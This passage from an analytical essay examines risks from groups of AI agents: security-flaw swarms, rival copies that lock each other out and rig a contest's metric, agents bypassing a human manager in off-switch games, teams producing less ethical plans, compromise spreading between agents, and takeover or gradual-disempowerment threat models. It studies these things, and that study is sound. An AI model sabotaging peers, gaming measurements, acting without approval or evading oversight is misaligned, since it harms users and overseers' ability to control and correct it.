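The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens. About half of its findings were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The swarm's advantage may have been its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so a company looking for flaws would benefit from using both. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only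 41 flaws, so the choice of model also mattered.

This swarm pursued a goal, but every member had been given that goal in its instructions. Removing the members that specialized in one kind of flaw would test whether the group pursued the goal as a single agent would. A well-organized group would reassign other members to look for that kind, while a collection of separate searchers would stop finding it. Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

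Building something together was much harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand them. Neither telling the agents which teams to form nor putting one agent in charge as chief executive made much difference.

The models failed in different ways. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared work and had a high proportion of their changes accepted, but they still didn't produce a good game.

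Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents had favored the worse option, while the facts favoring the better one were divided among them. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, because the agents were fully connected and most of the groups still failed to use information their members had. The success of Mythos 5 suggests that better agents may solve the problem, but in that case a single system might be nearly as capable as the network.

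### Copies with rival tasks

Anthropic instructed three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and many locked the others out of the computer or repeatedly shut down their work.

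How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologized, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. More capable agents weren't reliably more peaceful, since Mythos-class models could also use force more quickly.

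Each agent's instructions and its mistaken idea of the others' motives were enough to predict the fighting, and assuming a group goal would not have helped. Some of the truces are harder to predict from these alone. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version of the program that performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for ways of measuring performance that would seem neutral but favor its own version. When it won, the losers handed over the program and gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

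An observer would have predicted continued fighting from the agents' original instructions alone, but could have predicted the outcome from the contest's rule. The group resembled a small organization of the kind List and Pettit describe, in which members act on a collective decision that some of them would have opposed. The agents created the procedure themselves, without approval from any of their users. This is a modest form of collective agency at most, because the agreement settled one dispute and gave the group nothing further to pursue. Anthropic could test whether the agreement belonged to the group or only to the three agents that made it by replacing a loser with a fresh copy that had the old instructions and could read the record of the contest. The agreement would have some authority beyond the original agents if the copy accepted the result, but not if it started rewriting the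 program again.

### A million sign-ups and little influence

Moltbook, a Reddit-like online forum for AI agents, shows that having many agents may not be enough to produce much. The site had reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by February 2, 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Agents could start communities, write posts and reply to each other. Sign-ups don't measure how many agents were active, but the forum was still far larger than any of the other groups.

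*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "interaction without influence" on a forum of AI agents. The agents took little account of feedback and didn't adapt to the agents they talked to. Their topics seemed to depend on their underlying model or original instructions. The forum developed no lasting leaders or shared memory, and agents often made up the influential members they referred to.

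*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. This need not contradict the previous finding, because an agent can attract many replies without changing what other agents do, and the agents at the top may not stay there for long. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the activity was social at all, and concludes that Moltbook may have been largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behavior, or that social behavior among agents may take forms very different from human conversation.

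Moltbook gives the clearest result on the prediction test. If an agent's model and instructions predict its posts, and its contacts with other agents do not, a group goal has nothing left to explain. The other tests hardly apply, because the studies identified no outcome that the forum was moving toward. The posts would continue if engineers replaced half the agents, but that would show only that agents keep posting, not that the group has a goal.

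In the laboratory studies of conformity, agents readily followed a majority when they had nothing else on which to base a choice, whereas Moltbook's agents had their own instructions and no decision to make together. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had a common obstacle, a shared record of attempts to overcome it, and several days to use that record. Someone monitoring a population of agents should therefore worry less about its size than about whether many of the agents are stuck on the same problem and can read each other's notes. However, the Moltbook studies date from the site's first weeks, and agents that gained something by working together might have taken more interest in each other.

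## Whether aligning each member makes the group safe

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task, so better-behaved agents might have prevented it. This suggests that a simple way to make a group safe is to make every member aligned and corrigible. A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Christiano relied on something like this idea when he argued against Critch that firms with aligned software would not ruin their owners. The approach works only if safety is compositional, meaning that a group made up of safe members is itself safe.

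A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Being made of steel is compositional, but safety is not, since two medicines that are each safe alone can interact dangerously. Systems serving different owners can fail in this way, as the firms that drained a shared water source showed. More surprisingly, systems serving the same person can fail this way too.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

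Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, explained why an agent might leave its off switch enabled. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. It wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of gaining her $10 and a 40 percent chance of losing her $10. Acting at once is worth $2 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting is worth $6, because she will allow the action only when it helps. But if she judges correctly only 55 percent of the time, waiting is worth $1.50, so the agent does better by acting without her.

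*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extended this to two agents. In its main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. She knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Each agent can launch its campaign without her approval, wait for her decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of the budget and the second 60 percent, and the joint profit is the average of their separate profits, weighted by those shares. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both.

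The first agent expects these profits for the firm:

| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second campaign is scrapped, the first agent prefers to wait, so it is corrigible alone. The second agent is also corrigible alone. But when both campaigns are possible, the first agent prefers to launch whether the second waits or launches. If the second launches, waiting would leave the manager free to run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to be the worst outcome, and launching prevents this. The second agent would wait if the first did, but because the first launches, it launches too. The only stable outcome (without random choices) is that both launch without asking the manager, although both want the firm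 to make as much money as possible.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove when this can't happen. If the joint profit is simply the sum of the two separate profits, each agent's choice affects only its own part, and agents that wait alone will also wait together. For normally distributed beliefs, an agent on its own waits if:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

μ is the profit an agent expects from its action, σ² is the variance of that profit, and β measures how often the manager errs. An agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the manager is less reliable. When another agent is sure to act, the same test applies to how much the first agent's action would change the joint profit. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects a profit of 0.4 will wait. But if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the expected difference rises to 0.55, and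 the agent will launch.

Corrigibility in the additive case breaks down less easily than Agrawal and colleagues' term "knife-edge" suggests. An agent that expected a profit of 0.2 would wait despite the bonus. In the advertising example, their formula implies that it is stable for both agents to bypass the manager and launch only if each expects its own campaign to earn at least 0.3 and the other's to lose at least 0.3.

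The model also has only two agents, which choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't learn from each other. It assumes that they can override the manager. If the manager never erred, the problem would disappear, because leaving her an extra option could never make the result worse. The definition of incorrigibility also includes an agent that scraps its campaign without asking, which is harmless. In one case the paper plots, where each agent expects the same from both campaigns, this is the only kind of failure. The theorem shows that corrigibility isn't guaranteed to survive in a group, but not how often real agents will lose it.

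An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other's choice. With these payoffs, a system should wait if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to wait. To avoid the bad outcome, the systems need a reason to trust each other rather than better values.

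In all these examples, agents defer only because they expect waiting to produce a better result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes agents that put deferring to people and preserving access to the off switch ahead of their task. Such an agent should wait even if it expects a rival's campaign to lose money. Nayebi claims that the guarantee extends to agents that create further agents. The guarantee would still be of limited use in a market where competitors run agents without these priorities.

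### Teams that behave worse than one model

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to one copy of a model and to teams of copies with different roles. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a business plan for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team wrote a program that recommended news articles or decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

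AI graders scored the plans for business value and for ethics, based on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The programs' ethics scores depended on how much misinformation they recommended or how many sepsis cases they missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because single agents refused more often and refusals received high ethics scores. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which system wrote them also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

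One client was a bank that wanted more profit from borrowers who often refinanced or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer loans. A team of agents proposed finding them through low-income zip codes. Some of the team's members had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to the plan to defend the bank against regulators.

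The transcripts suggest two reasons for the difference. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, tended to leave ethics out of their work. Agents that did object emailed their colleagues, who ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors. The final plan therefore came mostly from the members willing to work on it. This selection within the team can produce a worse plan than a typical member would have written alone.

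Other failures were closer to ordinary mistakes. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. Of the program's top 50 articles, 88 percent were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program. Reviewers could have caught such errors, but they tended to run existing tests and approve the work.

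Role prompts could have distorted the comparison, because a model told to be a financial analyst may behave differently from one told to solve the whole problem. Shen and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving the single agent a list of the roles and asking it to simulate a discussion among them. But the single agent still saw the whole task, while each member of the team saw only part of it. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of dividing up the information. Testing a team whose members all saw the whole task would help separate the two.

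The ethics scores on the sepsis task may also reflect how many approaches the agents tried, rather than their scruples. Single agents mostly used a simple prompt that, at least with the newer Opus 4.5, tended to result in treating every patient, which is expensive but misses few cases. The teams tried more approaches and found cheaper ones that missed more cases.

### How much better members help

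When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared on two of the three kinds of task:

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

These scores run from 0 to 1. On the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them did not change. Even on the consultancy tasks, teams running Opus 4.5 occasionally produced very unethical plans for two of the clients.

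Not all older models showed the gap either. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format the emails its team depended on. The study shows that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, and that better training can sometimes prevent this.

Well-behaved members can also resist or report a group's misconduct, as some agents did in the DeepMind and Vaid experiments. But DeepMind's agents sent their complaints to an address that nobody checked, and the agents that objected in Vaid's consultancy lost contact with those they had been writing to. An agent that notices a problem needs to be able to reach a person even if the other agents try to prevent it.

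The proportion of aligned members matters too. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and told some agents to ignore ethics. Ethics scores rose with the share of ordinary agents, while the arrangement of the team made little difference. Even a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered a team's ethics score without a matching gain for the client. Aligning members is therefore worthwhile, but a company that aligned most of its agents couldn't count on them to restrain the rest.

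### Rules for the whole group

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing agents mainly through the market where they interact, while still requiring each agent to be aligned. They recommend several layers of protection because any single layer may fail. These are mostly proposals, so the evidence for them comes from other settings. Each remedy also suits some causes of harm better than others.

Charges address the harm that agents impose on others. In the example of the shared water source, pumping more brought a firm's shareholders a net gain of $9.5 million, so a charge above that amount would stop a firm whose software served only its shareholders. Small fees could also reduce crowding. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents that sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted would have paid $2,400, or about $20 per job. Such charges would help only if the agents or their owners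 cared about the cost. The harm must also be measured in advance, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for complex tasks.

Reputation and deposits are meant to deter misconduct by penalizing the agent or its owner. Under the proposal, each agent and any agents it creates would have identities they can't forge, linked to a legal owner. Otherwise a copy with a clean record could replace an agent with a bad one. An agent would also put down a deposit before taking on risky work. If misconduct gains $1,000 and inspectors catch it one time in ten, the deposit must exceed $10,000 to make misconduct unprofitable on average. The nearest evidence is from Vaid's networks, where warnings from honest agents greatly slowed the spread of cheating. Those agents had no deposits or lasting reputations, so the result supports sharing information about misconduct more than penalties.

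Auditing targets collusion and hidden coordination. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof record of agents' transactions and decisions, and software that searches it for signs such as circular trades or price-fixing. A record is useful only if somebody understands it, and OpenAI failed to recognize its agents' first message board. Audits are also better at finding messages than at finding tacit collusion, which doesn't require any messages.

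Safety rules can also put careful agents at a disadvantage. If checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose a less careful one, and selection will favor agents that skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. But customers will pay extra only if they benefit from the safety themselves or a regulator requires it.

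Trading halts interrupt runaway feedback, and the real-world evidence is best for them. Prices recovered just after the five-second pause during the Flash Crash, although we can't tell from one episode whether they would have recovered without it. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated versions for AI agents, from slowing down a few very active ones to pausing all nonessential activity. To stop a group completely, operators would also have to track work that its members had delegated to agents elsewhere. A halt would do little against colluding sellers, which could return to their collusive prices when trading resumed.

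Mixing different models reduces the chance that every member will fail at once, although models from different companies often share mistakes. It may also disrupt collusion, but a difference in model size alone did little in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Variety also has a drawback in Agrawal's model, where the advertising agents bypassed the manager because they disagreed about which campaign was good. According to the same formula, two agents with identical beliefs would never both launch without asking in that example.

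Who can apply these remedies depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those run by one organization, shared platforms where several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can quickly change the roles in its own consultancy. In the rural food trade, no wholesaler or haulier can charge the others for abandoning a village. The council could try to set up a shared platform with such a charge, but it would have to persuade or compel the firms to use it.

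## Which premises of the classic argument survive

The classic argument for catastrophic AI risk needs all five of its premises (goals, mismatch, power-seeking, capability and resistance) to hold. When optimization is spread over many moderately agentic systems, some of these premises fail as originally stated, but another mechanism may play the same role. For example, the council might struggle to bring wholesalers and hauliers onto a shared platform even though their software wouldn't deliberately try to stop it, as the system assumed in the classic argument would.

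### Goals

In the classic argument, the system has a lasting goal of its own. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that today's leading language models have no such final goal and instead serve the passing goals of millions of users. A group of systems built on these models would need something else to keep it working toward the same goal.

Selection can keep a population of AI systems producing the same outcome for years, and can lead to a new way of producing it if the old one is blocked. But this requires many rounds of copying some systems and discarding others, and it lasts only while buyers reward the outcome.

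A joint potential, like the one the drivers lowered, can take effect within days and keep a group in a bad state. But the drivers stop once they reach the potential's lowest point, whereas a system whose goal is to compute more decimals of pi never reaches such a point. A potential therefore doesn't explain why a group would keep expanding.

Correlated dispositions work immediately, but the copies' shared response may end when its trigger does.

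None of these mechanisms involves foresight. How much this matters depends on how long a catastrophe would take. If it would take decades, a goal that ends with a task won't last long enough, and selection has to take its place. But if very capable agents could do irreversible damage in a week, a goal that lasted only for a week-long task would be enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal for days, probably without any aim beyond their test.

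The view that a group can become an agent depends on the full premise of goal-directedness, because a group without a goal isn't an agent. The view that competition causes harm requires only selection. Copies of one model can all make the same disastrous mistake without having a goal, but they need a shared goal to help each other.

### Mismatch

A single system is mismatched if its goal differs from what people want, but a group can be mismatched even if only the outcome differs. The firms that drained a shared water source each served their shareholders faithfully. Similarly, agents that would each defer to a manager when working alone may not defer when working together.

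A group can also lose information that every member is supposed to pass on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous one. The model could answer about 96 percent of factual questions about the articles at first, but fewer than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Losing 6 percent of the remaining accuracy with each rewrite would be enough to cause this drop. Instructions that pass through a chain of agents could degrade in the same way, although newer models would probably lose less and could check the original.

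Harmless-looking tasks can also add up to a harmful one. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the work into subtasks that looked innocent, then gave these to other Claude agents. The case shows that someone who checks each agent's task separately can miss what the group is doing. It isn't evidence that groups drift toward harm by themselves, because the hackers supplied the harmful goal.

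This premise survives best because it requires the least. But it supports a weaker conclusion here than in the classic argument, where a powerful optimizer pursues the wrong goal to an extreme. The mismatch in a group may be no worse than a traffic jam, and many markets serve people fairly well. Skeptics can accept the premise and say that it describes familiar problems of markets and institutions. The competition view depends on the premise most, and its proponents have to explain why the mismatch would grow large enough to threaten humanity.

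### Power-seeking by planning and by selection

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), strategies that keep options open tend to be best for a wide range of goals. For example, suppose a program must choose between access to one database and access to three others, and it will later need one of the four but doesn't know which. If all four are equally likely, choosing the three gives it a 75 percent chance of having the one it needs. A planner can calculate this in advance and choose the three, or look for a way to get all four. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an extreme example of the same logic, in which a superintelligent theorem prover turns the planet into computing resources because each addition makes a proof more likely.

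A population of programs can shift toward broader access to data without any program planning it. Suppose there are four databases. 1,000 companies use programs that can access only one of them, and another 1,000 use programs that can access the other three. Every month, each company needs data from one of the four databases, chosen at random, and drops its program if the program can't supply it. After five months, about 237 of the programs with broad access will be left, but only about one with narrow access. If the companies replace the programs they dropped with copies of the survivors, nearly all of them will have programs with broad access.

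Selection is weaker than planning because it has no foresight. Almost nine in ten of the original programs failed, whereas a planner could have prepared before the first month. Selection also couldn't produce a program with access to all four databases unless somebody created one or a program acquired that access by accident.

The programs also wouldn't conceal what they held. If the companies withdrew unused permissions each month, broad access would stop being an advantage. A planner that expected the withdrawals might copy the data first or invent a reason to keep its access. Carlsmith lists other things a power-seeking system might do, such as making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals and weakening institutions that could respond. Most of these are useful mainly to a system that expects opposition. Selection can eventually favor hidden behavior, but only after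 audits have removed the behavior that auditors notice and left the rest.

An auditor could examine all 2,000 programs for signs of scheming and find nothing, because selection can increase their access without any program planning it. Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe, but developers who test one program at a time wouldn't see a change in the whole population's access.

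Resources can also outlast the agent that acquired them. Anderson reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running Claude Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Short-lived agents could build up shared resources this way. But the case doesn't show selection, because nobody found that agents with such accounts were more likely to survive or spread.

### Who controls the copying

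The companies in the database example rewarded broad access by accident. Hendrycks expects competition to reward selfishness more generally. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Developers also borrow improvements from each other's systems, which weakens selection. For example, a company could copy the better search method from a rival's program without copying the program's tendency to hoard permissions.

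*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, the opposite of selfish. It warns that AI will flatter people with unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. If so, selection could weaken power-seeking but worsen the mismatch, because every user might get a pleasing answer while public debate got worse.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He therefore doesn't think planning is a safer basis than selection for predicting power-seeking. He and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people will keep control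 of how AI systems are copied.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, are less confident that they will. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behavior and may miss rare failures. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a million copies each used once a day will produce it about ten times a day.

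Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. That would be difficult for models that anyone can download.

Experiments give each side some support. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude groups kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. Competition didn't always produce selfishness, and the result depended on the model.

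In another case, Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to do business tasks. Anderson reports that Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. As Müller and colleagues fear, the developers had produced traits they didn't want, but they noticed the traits and removed them, as breeders can. They might have missed misconduct that happened rarely or only in a large population.

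Domestication also protects the breeder more than anyone else. A haulier could breed software that obeys it perfectly and still stops deliveries to every village, because the haulier isn't harmed when the villages lose service.

Estep proposes a different substitute, in which people seek power on behalf of AI. Companies protect their models from theft and interference, improve them, and obtain money, energy and computing power for them. These goals are close to the ones Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI systems to pursue for themselves. People can plan ahead, so this process avoids the main weakness of selection. Estep expects them to hand over more and more decisions to AI, possibly until it has complete control.

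The evidence for the beginning of this process is good, since companies openly acquire these resources, but the evidence for its end is much weaker. Estep cites Anthropic's statement that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging, but people can delegate writing code and still decide what to build.

The view that a group could become a dangerous agent depends heavily on the premise that the group would seek power. The competition view does not depend on the software seeking anything, because firms already try to keep and add to what they own.

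### Capability

Adding agents increases a group's capability only if the extra work is worth more than the time lost to coordination. Suppose each of N agents can do one unit of work a day but loses 1 percent of its time to every colleague. The group's output is:

N[1 − 0.01(N − 1)]

Fifty agents working together produce 25.5 units a day, but 100 produce only one. If the 100 agents could work separately, they would produce 100 units. Real groups can reduce the loss by dividing into teams, but the difference between joint and separate work helps explain why Anthropic's agents were much better at searching for security flaws than at building a game together.

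Having many agents can matter even if it doesn't make them more efficient. Anderson points out that attackers who work in parallel can do more before defenders respond. If a break-in takes 1,000 hours of work that agents can divide perfectly, one agent will need about six weeks and 1,000 agents will need an hour.

A group can also combine one agent's skills with another's lack of safeguards. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that paired a capable model, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker one whose safeguards had been disabled. Each model alone produced insecure code in less than 3 percent of attempts, but together they did so in 43 percent. A person supplied the aim and the method for dividing the work, so the result is evidence about groups' capabilities but not their goals.

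None of these results shows that a group of limited systems could overpower humanity, which is what pessimistic skeptics doubt. The group would also depend on people for electricity, chips, repairs and customers. Hendrycks expects AI systems to outgrow such dependence eventually, as they do in Critch's stories. While that dependence lasted, people could stop the group by refusing to supply it, if enough of them agreed to.

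If AI systems do people's work more cheaply in nearly every role, as the account of gradual disempowerment assumes, that is enough for people to gradually lose influence, and the systems don't have to win a fight. People's dependence on the systems then matters more than the systems' dependence on people.

### Resistance

A group of moderately agentic systems cannot be shut down with one switch, but it also has no unified will to resist shutdown. Removing one haulier's program may do little if a competitor's program takes over the same routes. Copies of one model are easier to stop when they all run on one company's servers, because that company can switch them all off at once. Nobody can do that if the hauliers have downloaded the model.

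Dependence on a service can make software hard to stop even if the software doesn't resist. When the hauliers first automate, experienced dispatchers might be able to take over from the programs in three days. Ten years later, most of those dispatchers have retired and a takeover would need 60 days. The programs do the same harm to villages every year, but stopping them has become 20 times as disruptive. The council may reasonably decide not to try, even though no program has done anything to prevent a shutdown.

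Hendrycks expects especially savvy agents to make themselves essential to power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives. He also suggests that agents could take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might grant them a right not to be switched off. But people can come to rely on a useful system, or grow fond of it, even if it isn't trying to make that happen.

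This kind of barrier is easier to remove than deliberate resistance. The council could train new dispatchers, switch off the programs in one district, and restart them if shops ran out of food. Each trial shutdown would make the full shutdown safer. A planner, by contrast, might treat the first trial as a warning and prepare to resist.

The people who profit from the systems can resist correction even though the systems themselves don't, as emitters do in Carlsmith's example of climate change. The competition view therefore depends on owners and users continuing to defend the software even as the danger becomes clear, not on the software defending itself. Skeptics who trust institutions expect this resistance to give way before the damage becomes permanent.

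### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

A sudden takeover would require many systems to act at a good moment, do different jobs and carry on when people fought back. Selection can't prepare a population for all of this together, because it requires repeated trials and there may have been no earlier takeovers. Smaller break-ins could select for useful skills, but not for waiting until the whole group is ready.

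Copies of one model could act simultaneously if a trigger in shared code affected them all, as Anderson fears. A trigger could also spread between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If every compromised agent compromised one more at each step, 20 steps would reach a million agents (2^20 is about 1.05 million).

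But a takeover requires more than simultaneous action. Copies that shared only a weakness might all stop delivering food on the same day. This could be deadly, but people could start repairing the damage without the copies opposing them. To take and keep control, the agents would have to divide the work and adapt to people's responses. The July agents did both on a small scale, but most of them ran on an unusually persistent and capable model. A sudden takeover is therefore still possible if a trigger gives many capable agents a common goal for long enough. This is close to the classic argument, except that the goal is temporary.

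The argument that people could gradually lose influence survives with weaker assumptions about AI. It requires harmful outcomes, systems that can replace people in most roles, and growing dependence on those systems. Gradual loss isn't necessarily more likely than a takeover, because the argument for it makes stronger assumptions about people. They would have to keep failing to act for years, while a takeover might give them only days to act.

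Gradual dependence can also turn a correlated failure that people would once have survived into a catastrophe, even if no system seeks power. In the first year of automation, a fault that stopped every haulier's program would interrupt deliveries for three days, but after ten years it would interrupt them for two months.

The table gives the fate of each premise for groups of moderately agentic systems, and marks whether each entry rests on evidence or argument:

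| Premise | Fate | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Weakened: no clear case of a group with a lasting goal of its own (evidence) | Selection over years (evidence for firms, argument for AI); a shared trigger over hours or days (mostly argument) |
| Mismatch | Survives for outcomes, even if members' aims are harmless (evidence on a small scale, argument for catastrophe) | Costs to outsiders (argument); information lost between agents and harmful work divided into innocent tasks (evidence) |
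| Power-seeking | Fails if no member plans beyond its task (argument) | Survival of systems that hold more resources (argument); people acquiring resources for AI (evidence), then giving up control (argument) |
| Capability | Survives for work that agents can do separately (evidence); doubtful for overpowering humanity (argument) | Replacing people in nearly every role (argument) |
| Resistance | Fails as a deliberate effort by the whole group (argument) | Dependence on the service (argument); opposition from people who profit (evidence from climate change, argument for AI) |
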